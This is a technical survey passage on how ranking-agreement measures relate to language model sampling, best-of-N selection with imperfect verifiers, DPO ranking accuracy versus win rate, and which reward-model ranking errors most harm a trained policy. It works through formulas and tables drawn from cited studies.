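Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, give a small example with top-2 sampling. One response has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so its overall probability is 0.032. The other has 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives 0.024. After the opening token, top-2 sampling keeps 0.8 of the probability at each step of the first response and 0.7 at each step of the second. Rescaling raises the first response's probability to 0.0625 and the second's to 0.070, which reverses their order.

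The effect seems to have been small in the model Tan and colleagues tested. They sampled with ordinary token-level methods, then accepted or rejected samples to imitate the whole-response versions. They accepted over 95% of the samples, and would have accepted all of them if the two versions had been identical. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) suggests the distortion may even be useful, because whole-response versions of truncation gave more repetitive text in its experiments. A test that ranks candidates by the policy's original probabilities may therefore be a fair approximation for an application that truncates, but only a comparison under the actual settings can confirm this.

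### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-$N$ sampling, the policy's ranking determines which $N$ responses the program draws, and the reward model's ranking determines which of those the user sees.

To see which part of the reward model's ranking matters, give each response a quantile $u$, the share of the policy's outputs that the reward model scores lower. If there are no ties, a random draw is equally likely to have any quantile from 0 to 1. The highest of $N$ independent draws is below $u$ only if all of them are, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the selected response's quantile:

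$$f(u) = N u^{N-1}$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling gives more weight to the top of the reward model's ranking, and this weighting gets steeper as $N$ grows. It is mild with $N = 2$, where only 19% of selected responses come from the top tenth. With $N = 16$, the selected response comes from the top tenth with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, and from the bottom half about once in 65,000 times.

In the running example, the policy's errors and the reward model's errors behave very differently as $N$ grows. The costs below are relative to a policy and a reward model that both have the right order:

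| Error | $N = 1$ | $N = 4$ | $N = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy swaps A and B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Policy swaps D and E | 0.05 | 0.0001 | Almost 0 |
| Reward model swaps A and B | 0 | 0.64 | 0.996 |
| Reward model swaps D and E | 0 | 0.0004 | Almost 0 |

With 16 drafts, A almost always appears whether its probability is 0.40 or 0.30, so the policy's mistake hardly matters. B almost always appears too, and the reward model wrongly ranks it above A. That mistake lowers average quality by nearly the full gap between the two responses.

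Larger errors in the reward model can make extra drafts harmful. Two reward models each have a tau of 0.2 with the true order. One ranks the worst response first (E A B C D) and the other ranks the best response last (B C D E A). With the original policy, the average quality of the selected response is:

| Drafts | Perfect reward model | E A B C D | B C D E A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
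| 2 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

With two drafts, E seldom appears, so ranking it first does little harm. Ranking A last does more, because it passes over the policy's most common response. With 16 drafts, E appears 56% of the time, and a ranking that puts it first selects it whenever it appears. For large $N$, the table therefore supports AP correlation with positions taken from the ranking under test, which favours B C D E A. Taking positions from the reference ranking instead favours the ranking with E first, which does better with two drafts but worse with 16.

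### What an imperfect selector can do

Several recent papers work out best-of-N accuracy for questions with right and wrong answers. They often call the model that scores the drafts a verifier, which may be a reward model or a language model instructed to grade answers. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that the share $c$ of the policy's answers that are right and the verifier's ROC curve together determine the accuracy on a given question.

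The ROC curve describes what happens as one lowers the score needed to accept an answer. For each share $F$ of wrong answers that get through, it gives the share $T(F)$ of right answers that get through. A selector that scores at random has $T(F) = F$. At a given threshold, the share of all answers that score lower is

$$u(F) = (1-c)(1-F) + c\,(1-T(F))$$

A wrong answer wins if it scores higher than the other $N-1$ drafts. Adding this up over all wrong answers and subtracting from one gives the exact accuracy:

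$$\text{accuracy}_N = 1 - (1-c)\,N\int_0^1 u(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

This is the density $Nu^{N-1}$ again, applied to the wrong answers.

For two drafts, the formula for the gain over a single draft simplifies to $c(1-c)(2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)$, where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. This area is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. So $2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1$ is Kendall's tau restricted to right–wrong pairs, which makes this unweighted measure the right one to use for best-of-2.

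For very large $N$, only the start of the curve matters. If its slope there is $s$, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{s\,c}{s\,c + 1 - c}$$

This is the share of right answers among the very highest scores. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy approaches 1.

Two selectors with the same AUC can make different ranking errors. In a hypothetical example, half of the policy's answers are right. Selector X gives its top score to half of the right answers, while selector Y gives its bottom score to half of the wrong ones. Each scores the remaining answers at random and has an AUC of 0.75.

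| Drafts | Selector X | Selector Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 79% | 66% |
| 16 | 99% | 67% |

Selector X's errors are among its low-ranked responses, which best-of-N seldom selects. Selector Y mixes right and wrong answers at the top of its ranking, and its best-of-N results soon stop improving as N grows.

Dorner and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, estimated the ROC curves of several language models acting as graders, and used the curves to predict best-of-$N$ accuracy closely. On one arithmetic question, the graders gave almost identical results up to $N = 3$ and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K set of school math problems, a 4-billion-parameter grader matched a 32-billion-parameter one at small $N$ but did worse at larger $N$. The paper also proves that results for small $N$ can't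 determine eventual accuracy, since they are compatible with either 0 or 1. A team that plans to sample many answers has to examine the top of the grader's ranking directly.

Accuracy can fall as $N$ grows only if the ROC curve isn't concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a simple way for this to happen. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves, and the right answers have the higher mean $\mu$ but the smaller standard deviation $\sigma$. Two drafts then help, because a right answer usually beats a wrong one. But the highest of $n$ scores grows roughly like $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the more widely spread wrong answers eventually overtake the right ones. Setting the two expressions equal gives an approximate crossover:

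$$n^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

The crossover comes at about 7 drafts if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, but at about 3,000 if the standard deviations differ by only 0.25.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 stored responses per problem with six reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline in accuracy seem common. They also tried stopping early at an estimated crossover. For the reward model with the most frequent declines, this reduced the number of responses and improved accuracy where a decline occurred, but it didn't improve accuracy where more responses kept helping.

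An average error across all responses can hide this danger. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss from best-of-N grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error. The proof uses an overrated response that the language model generates with probability at least $3/N$. This response is rare enough to add little to the average error, but it appears among $N$ drafts at least 95% of the time.

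Some programs use the selector only to accept or reject answers, then return an accepted one at random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that accuracy on a question then levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose 5% of answers are right, and the selector accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 4.5% of all answers are right and accepted, and 9.5% are wrong and accepted, so accuracy levels off at about 32%. The order of answers within the accepted or rejected group makes no difference. Only errors that move an answer across the acceptance threshold affect accuracy, so a measure with a cut-off fits this method better than one with gradual weights.

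### Do the candidates represent what the policy writes?

These examples assume that the policy can write only five responses. A real policy can write an enormous number, and a handful of long candidates holds almost none of its probability. If the candidates hold a share $m$ of the total probability, the effect calculated for each swap within the set must be multiplied by $m$. Under plain sampling, almost no error in a typical candidate set therefore reaches users directly. The test is informative only if the policy treats similar texts in the same way.

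When one answer has many wordings, a correct ranking of individual texts can still mislead anyone who uses it to predict what the policy writes. Suppose a good answer has 600 wordings with a probability of 0.1% each, and a bad answer has a single wording with a probability of 2%. In a candidate set with one text of each kind, the bad answer ranks first because it is 20 times as probable. But users see the good answer 60% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time.

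When responses end in a short final answer, as in mathematics, a better test is to sample many responses and count how often each answer appears. For open-ended writing, a team can at least draw the candidates from the policy itself. Haldar and colleagues drew theirs from four other models, whose styles a given policy might never produce. But with candidates drawn from the policy, each new policy needs a new reference ranking, and the candidate sets will contain few terrible responses.

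In best-of-N, even a perfect selector can't return a good response that isn't among the drafts. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one of $N$ drafts is right. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Even high coverage doesn't guarantee good selection. With enough drafts, coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stayed near 43%.

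Rankings also have a general weakness on hard prompts: they always put some response first, even if none is acceptable. If 1% of a policy's responses are acceptable, 16 drafts contain no acceptable response 85% of the time, and even a perfect ranking then returns a bad one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) finds that best-of-N becomes prone to false acceptances in this case, where the winning response scores as acceptable but isn't. Preventing them requires a score with a meaningful threshold, so that the program can reject the whole batch.

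*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) studies how the generator and the selector together limit performance. It compares a sampling method with the best policy that stays within a chosen distance of the original model. As that distance grows, the method's shortfall first increases, because the best policy moves away from what the model usually writes. The shortfall may then shrink if the selector is accurate enough, and eventually it levels off. The paper's formulas measure the selector's accuracy with Youden's index, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A better selector reduces the shortfall, but the size of the reduction also depends on what the generator can produce.

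### Are more probable responses better?

Sharpening a policy's distribution helps only if its more probable responses are better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that, if the reward model is exactly right, preference training makes high-quality outputs more likely than they were under the starting policy. But even an ideally trained policy can give a worse response a higher probability than a better one.

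In a related 2024 study, Tan and colleagues collected 50,000 responses under 25 sampling settings from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that its developers had trained to be helpful. They compared each response's reward with its probability under the starting policy. Across individual responses, the rank correlation was 0.38, so more probable responses tended to have higher rewards. But across large resampled collections of responses, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93.

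The reversal follows from the formula for the optimum, in which $\log\pi^*$ equals $\log\pi_0 + r/\beta$ plus a constant. In a large sample from the trained policy, the average of $\log\pi^*$ is close to a fixed value, so a collection with a lower average $\log\pi_0$ must have a higher average reward. Collections that Tan and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures did have lower probability under the starting policy and higher reward. But these results are about the starting policy's probabilities and pool responses to many prompts, so they can't show whether a trained policy ranks the responses to one prompt correctly.

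Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested more directly whether models give higher probability to their own correct responses. They used Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 models on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, code and instruction following. Across the prompts in a benchmark, models with further training after pretraining mostly gave higher probability to correct responses. Among 32 responses to the same prompt, however, the rank correlations were spread evenly around zero. Only MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had a positive average.

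The difference probably comes from the prompts. Responses to easy questions tend to be both more probable and more often correct than responses to hard ones. This produces a correlation across prompts even if probability doesn't indicate which response to a given prompt is better. Pooling prompts makes reward models look better in the same way. On a software engineering benchmark, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 when comparing drafts across tasks but 0.75 within tasks. Users choose between responses to their own prompt, so the relevant measure is agreement within each prompt.

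Zenn and Geiping also give a formula that connects this correlation to sampling. If whole-response sharpening raises probabilities to the power $\alpha$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\alpha}\big(q, \log\pi(y\mid x)\big)$$

Sharpening raises average quality only while quality and log-probability are positively correlated among the responses the policy actually writes. They are in the running example, where halving the temperature raises average quality from 7.7 to 8.9. In real models with correlations near zero, sharpening should change quality little on average. This fits the experiments, in which changing a method's settings usually made the outputs more probable but didn't reliably make them more accurate.

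A program can sample several answers and choose the most common one, which gives each sample an equal vote, or it can give more probable answers a larger vote. In voting experiments with ordinary low-temperature sampling, equal votes mostly did better. Probable answers already appear more often in the sample, so giving them a larger vote counts their probability twice, which helps only if probability is a good guide to correctness.

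These policies may still give good responses higher probability than terrible ones, even though the correlation is near zero. Zenn and Geiping drew the 32 responses at a temperature of 0.25, so nearly all of them were fairly probable, and a narrow range of probabilities weakens any correlation. A candidate set that includes a weak model's responses would cover a wider range and might show much better agreement, but that agreement would be of little use for judging how well probability ranks the responses that the policy is likely to write. The correlation also tended to be higher on prompts that a model usually answered correctly, so probability seems to be least reliable for ranking responses on hard prompts, where choosing well among them would help most.

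## Whether a policy's ranking predicts the quality of what it writes

Developers usually judge a trained policy by its win rate, but Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) point out in *AMaPO* that measuring it repeatedly during training takes a lot of work. Each measurement needs new responses and a judge to compare them. Checking how the policy ranks a fixed list of responses takes much less work, so it would be useful if policies that rank well also write well.

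### How well trained models rank responses

Chen and colleagues tested more than a dozen open models on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. On human preferences, the preference-trained models ordered about 60% of pairs correctly at best, and often fewer than half. One synthetic dataset was much easier. Zephyr, the DPO-trained model, had a length-normalised accuracy of 95% there, but its starting policy already had 94%.

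Preference training often changed ranking accuracy little. On Alpaca Farm, a set of pairs that several people had rated, Zephyr's length-normalised accuracy was 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after. On test conversations from Anthropic, it rose from 49.5% to 50.9%, which may be noise.

Even ideal training can leave some pairs misordered, so low accuracy doesn't prove that training failed. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate an *idealised ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs that a perfectly trained policy would order correctly. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, so a pair counts as correct if this factor exceeds the starting policy's odds in favour of the worse response.

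The estimate of $\alpha$, the share of raters who prefer the better response, came from Alpaca Farm's four raters per pair, and $\beta$ took five values from 0.01 to 10. Zephyr's idealised accuracy with length-normalised scores ranged from 86% to 100%, with a median of 98%, compared with an actual accuracy of 54%.

These ideal figures are only a rough guide. The 98% comes from putting per-token averages into a formula that holds for whole-response probabilities. With whole-response probabilities, Zephyr's accuracy was 42% and the ideal was at least 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta = 10$, even a unanimous vote only doubles the better response's odds, which would rarely change the order of two long texts, so the ideal should be close to the starting policy's accuracy, also about 42%. But at $\beta = 0.1$, which Haldar and colleagues used, a unanimous vote multiplies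 the odds by about $10^{30}$. Ideal training would then correct many pairs, so Zephyr's lack of improvement still needs an explanation.

### Why DPO leaves pairs misordered

Let $m$ be the log-probability of the better response minus that of the worse one, and let $c$ be the worse response's head start, meaning how much higher its log-probability was under the starting policy. DPO's loss for the pair is

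$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Before training, $m = -c$, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, whether its order is right or wrong. The order is right when $m \ge 0$. Putting $m = 0$ into the formula gives the threshold that Chen and colleagues prove: the policy orders the pair correctly if and only if

$$L \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold falls quickly as the head start grows:

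| Head start of the worse response ($c$) | Loss needed for the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

If each token has a probability of one half, a response that is seven or eight tokens shorter starts with a log-probability about 5 higher. DPO gives a pair less weight in the gradient as the pair's loss falls. If the dispreferred response starts with a log-probability 50 higher, the pair's weight is about 75 times smaller when the order is about to change than at the start of training.

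In experiments with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrected misordered pairs and mostly widened the gap in pairs already in the right order. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs when its loss on held-out data was lowest. The hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

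Ranking responses by implicit reward makes a policy look better than ranking them by probability, because the implicit reward orders a pair correctly as soon as the pair's DPO loss falls below 0.69. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, reports that DPO raised accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. But it ranked responses by probability before DPO and by implicit reward afterwards, so the increase doesn't show that the better responses became more likely than the worse ones.

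### Near the starting policy and far from it

Chen and colleagues also followed accuracy and win rate through DPO training of the Pythia model. At each checkpoint, a GPT-4 judge compared the model's responses with those of the starting policy on 500 prompts from the training data. Early on, accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so an ordinary check for overfitting would not have caught the decline.

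They then varied the starting policy's weight in the loss by multiplying $c$ by a number from 0 to 2. At 0, the head start disappears and any pair with a loss below 0.69 is in the right order, which makes high accuracy much easier to reach. But accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when the multiplier was 1.25 or more.

These results come from one fairly small model and one dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the two responses too far apart damages the writing ability a model gained in pretraining, but they call this speculation. They also do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. A model could learn to classify the pairs very well and still write poor text.

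For example, suppose the starting policy gives the better response a probability of 4% and the worse one 6%, and training lowers these to 1% and 0.1%. The order is now correct, but the policy writes something else 98.9% of the time, up from 90%. Its win rate depends almost entirely on those other responses, whose quality the pair's ranking doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses, so some of that probability must have moved to texts outside the training data.

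Other experiments fit this account. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracked the average gap in log-probability between better and worse responses. The models with the largest gaps often did not write better, and very large gaps went with lower win rates, especially after 1,000 steps of DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) predicts win rate from distance alone. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, win rate roughly follows

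$$d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. When both are positive, the curve rises to a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. A developer who uses ranking accuracy to follow training should therefore also watch how far the policy has moved.

### Why order alone can't settle it

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions for evaluating a policy from preference data. If the policy and the baseline each always give one fixed response, the score must rise with the chance that people prefer the policy's response. And if a policy is a mixture of two others, its score must be the same mixture of their scores. The prompts and the baseline must count in proportion too. They prove that the only measures that meet these conditions have the form

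$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from the baseline and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves its input unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy violates the mixture condition. Suppose one policy ranks two responses correctly, giving the better one a probability of 30% and the worse one 10%, and another ranks them incorrectly, giving them 1% and 2%. A program that picks one of the two policies at random for each request gives them 15.5% and 6%. Its ranking accuracy on this pair is 1, although half its responses come from a policy that scores 0. AP correlation and top-1 accuracy have the same problem because they also use only the order.

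This proof is about what a measure means, so it doesn't rule out ranking accuracy as a predictor of writing quality. However, Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier experiments in which accuracy on fixed responses had little correlation with win rate.

### Comparing training methods

A developer may also want to know which of several training methods produces the model that writes best. Deng and colleagues trained four models with several methods and measured both pairwise accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of difficult pairs, and win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The win rates below are corrected for response length. α-DPO is another variant of DPO, and AMaPO is the paper's own method, which focuses training more on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

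| Accuracy / win rate (%) | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 55.8 / 15.1 | 56.5 / 21.5 | 58.4 / 17.2 | 58.1 / 24.3 |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 54.6 / 18.2 | 56.9 / 22.0 | 58.2 / 21.7 | 58.6 / 26.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.2 / 26.8 | 54.9 / 32.1 | 55.2 / 34.2 | 55.5 / 34.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 53.4 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 44.7 | 55.0 / 46.6 | 56.5 / 46.1 |

The method with higher accuracy also has the higher win rate in 19 of the 24 pairwise comparisons within rows. But 12 of those 19 involve DPO, which is worst on both measures in every row. Among the other three methods, the more accurate one has the higher win rate in 7 of 12 comparisons, hardly more than chance.

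Whether ranking accuracy predicts writing quality also depends on the kind of pairs tested. RM-Bench has easy pairs, where the better response also has the better style, and hard pairs, where its style is worse. DPO had the highest accuracy on easy pairs for three of the four models and the lowest on hard pairs for all four. On Llama3-8B-Base, its accuracy was 91.6% on easy pairs and 15.0% on hard ones. Selecting a method by its accuracy on easy pairs would have favored DPO, which had the lowest win rate.

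Deng and colleagues also varied AMaPO's own $\beta$, which controls the strength of its training signal. As $\beta$ increased, accuracy and win rate both rose and then fell, with the best results at a $\beta$ of about 3, so accuracy doesn't always keep rising after win rate starts to decline.

### Whole rankings and the top response

A test with only two responses can't show whether the top of a list matters more than the rest. Haldar and colleagues used their sets of five responses to train and test policies with their method, f-RPO. Its versions differ in how they measure the separation between high-ranked and low-ranked responses, and the best two use reverse KL divergence and total variation.

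Each policy was trained five times and tested on 369 prompts. These are the results before and after training with the reverse KL version. Random orders would average 0, 50% and 20%.

| Model | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.03 → 0.16 | 51.6% → 56.7% | 23.9% → 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.04 → 0.15 | 48.6% → 56.6% | 20.3% → 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 → 0.48 | 67.9% → 69.8% | 29.3% → 29.8% |

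Even after training, every model ranked the wrong response first on about 70% of prompts. The largest model was much better at ordering the whole list but hardly better at finding the best response. This could be because it mainly recognised the weak model's responses. Before training, its results were fairly close to the 70% pairwise accuracy and 25% top-1 accuracy of a policy that gets only the last place right.

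Haldar and colleagues also measured win rates against each untrained model on 805 prompts. Their appendix gives exact ranking results for the same methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. PL-DPO, which extends DPO to ranked lists, and Mallows-RCPO are rival methods.

| Method | Spearman | Top-1 accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.154 | 27.3% | 70.1% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.129 | 26.7% | 81.2% |
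| PL-DPO | 0.047 | 24.7% | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 0.039 | 24.1% | 58.8% |

Spearman's correlation and top-1 accuracy put the four methods in the same order, so neither predicts win rate better. Both correctly place the two f-RPO versions above the two rivals but get the order within each pair wrong. The error in ordering the rivals means little, because the differences between them are small enough to be noise on all three measures.

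The mismatch between ranking and win rate is harder to dismiss for the f-RPO versions. The total variation version's win rate is 11 points higher than the reverse KL version's, far more than chance in the choice of 805 prompts would explain. Reverse KL leads by 0.025 on Spearman's correlation, about three times the standard error of the difference across training runs, and by 0.6 points on top-1 accuracy. But the standard errors don't cover the choice of test prompts, and 0.6 points is only about two prompts out of 369. Reverse KL's lead in ranking is therefore small and uncertain, while its responses were clearly worse.

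Some of the mismatch may arise because policies can produce kinds of text that the candidate sets don't contain. When asked which dog breed is smallest, the PL-DPO model repeated the question and then printed one token over and over until it reached the length limit. Both f-RPO models named the Chihuahua. The five candidates came from models already trained to follow instructions, so a ranking test would rarely penalise a policy for this kind of failure, but a judge reading the policy's own responses would notice it immediately.

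On Qwen2.5-7B the two ranking measures disagree:

| Method | Spearman | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.486 | 28.4% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.483 | 29.8% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 0.467 | 29.8% |
| PL-DPO | 0.453 | 30.5% |
| Before training | 0.439 | 29.3% |

Top-1 accuracy ranks the four methods in the opposite order to Spearman's correlation, apart from one tie, and places total variation below the untrained model. Win rates for these policies could show which measure better predicts response quality, but Haldar and colleagues don't report them. The highest and lowest top-1 accuracies differ by only about eight prompts, so a different test set might change the order.

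### What a model writes and what it endorses

A policy's ranking can also disagree with the model's own judgement. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gemma-2-2B, which gives "fruit" as the most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" but answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. Earlier researchers measured this gap by asking a model to check the answers it was most likely to give. Rodriguez and colleagues compare a model's probabilities with its yes-or-no confidence across all candidate answers, including unlikely ones. They want a model's judgements to be consistent even for answers it wouldn't write, because developers use models to grade other models' work.

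Their training method shows that agreement over a whole list can improve while the top gets worse. It takes pairs of answers and trains the model to be more confident in a yes for the answer it was more likely to write. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, this raised Gemma's correlation between probability and confidence from 0.19 to 0.57. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the correct answer, so it is 1 if that answer always comes first. It fell from 0.53 to 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.18, and raised the mean reciprocal rank to 0.59.

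However, the same method raised both measures for Gemma on a test of word categories, and it had little effect on how Llama models ranked correct TriviaQA answers. The TriviaQA correlation covers only correct answers and pools different questions, so it doesn't measure how well the model ranks answers to one question. It also compares the model with itself, and a model can consistently give its own mistakes high scores.

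### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have directly tested whether top-weighted or unweighted agreement better predicts the quality of what a policy writes. Haldar and colleagues come closest, but they report both exact ranking results and win rates for only one model, and the measures agree on that model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses NDCG, RBO, weighted tau and Spearman's correlation, but it uses them to compare rankings of reward models with the performance of the policies those reward models produce.

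A direct test would need many policies, a shared collection of candidate sets, and win rates precise enough to distinguish the policies. Researchers could then calculate tau, AP correlation and top-1 accuracy from the same rankings and see which best predicts win rate. They would have to compare policies at similar distances from the starting policy, because distance could affect win rate and rank agreement differently. Haldar and colleagues' 7B policies would be a good place to start, because the choice of measure there changes which method looks best.

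## Which ranking errors in a reward model damage the trained policy

Researchers have scored how well several reward models rank fixed responses, trained a policy on each model, and checked which scores predicted the results. A similar comparison is still missing for policies. Researchers have also worked out in theory which reward model errors are magnified by training.

### Mistakes among the highest-scored responses

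Ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so mistakes should matter most where the reward model's scores are highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a theorem along these lines. Let $u$ be a response's quantile in the reward model's ranking, meaning the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the response at that quantile, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained policy's average quality is then

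$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The response at quantile $u$ has weight $e^{u/\beta}$, so a response at quantile 0.95 has $e^{0.9/\beta}$ times the weight of one at 0.05. This ratio is 2.5 when $\beta = 1$ and 90 when $\beta = 0.2$.

The theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's responses, so a policy's average quality is also its win rate against the starting policy. It also assumes that the reward model's scores have the same even spread, so the reward model can misplace responses but can't change the overall distribution of scores. The KL divergence from the starting policy therefore depends only on $\beta$, and the theorem compares reward models at equal KL divergence. Finally, it assumes that the reward model gives equally good responses equal scores and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real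 reward models meet none of these conditions exactly.

Zhang and colleagues calculated win rates for reward models that reverse the order of the best or the worst responses and get the rest right. If the reversed share is half, their formula gives:

| $\beta$ | KL from starting policy | Correct ranking | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
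| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

With light training, reversing the reward model's ranking of the top half of responses reduces the benefit of training about as much as reversing the bottom half. With heavy training, reversing the top half removes nearly all the benefit, while reversing the bottom half has almost no effect.

By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the worst ranking error is to put a bad response at the top. At $\beta = 0.2$, moving the worst tenth of responses to the top lowers the win rate from 0.807 to 0.51, and moving the best tenth to the bottom lowers it to 0.71. Reversing only the top tenth lowers it to 0.803, because all of those responses are very good. This emphasis differs somewhat from their conclusion that a reward model needs to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. AP correlation also heavily penalises putting a bad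 response at the top when it takes positions from the ranking under test.

They also report that ranking just the top 10% of responses correctly brings the win rate close to the optimum at moderate distances from the starting policy, and that ranking the top 40% correctly is nearly enough at any distance. The 10% result holds only with fairly heavy training. If the other 90% are in reverse order, the win rate is 0.49 at $\beta = 0.2$, slightly worse than no training, and 0.84 at $\beta = 0.05$.

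### Rubrics that separate good answers

Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea with rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics from the prompts alone. To refine a rubric, it compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

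The pairs came from a "good" model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a "great" one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a more diverse group of strong models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. They also measured how often the rubrics ranked pairs of answers the same way as GPT-4.1, both for pairs from Qwen3-8B (the high-reward region) and for pairs from the untrained base model (the low-reward region).

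| Pairs used to refine the rubrics | High-reward accuracy | Low-reward accuracy | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

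The researchers counted ties as wrong, and rubrics often gave two good answers the same score, so high-reward accuracies below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

Replacing the good pair with a great one is the most informative comparison. It raised high-reward accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered low-reward accuracy by 1.2, and the win rate rose by 3 to 4 points in every domain, as the theorem predicts. But adding diversity to the four great pairs lowered accuracy in the high-reward region and raised it in the low-reward region, and win rates still rose. Five sets of rubrics can't show how much each region contributes to the win rate.

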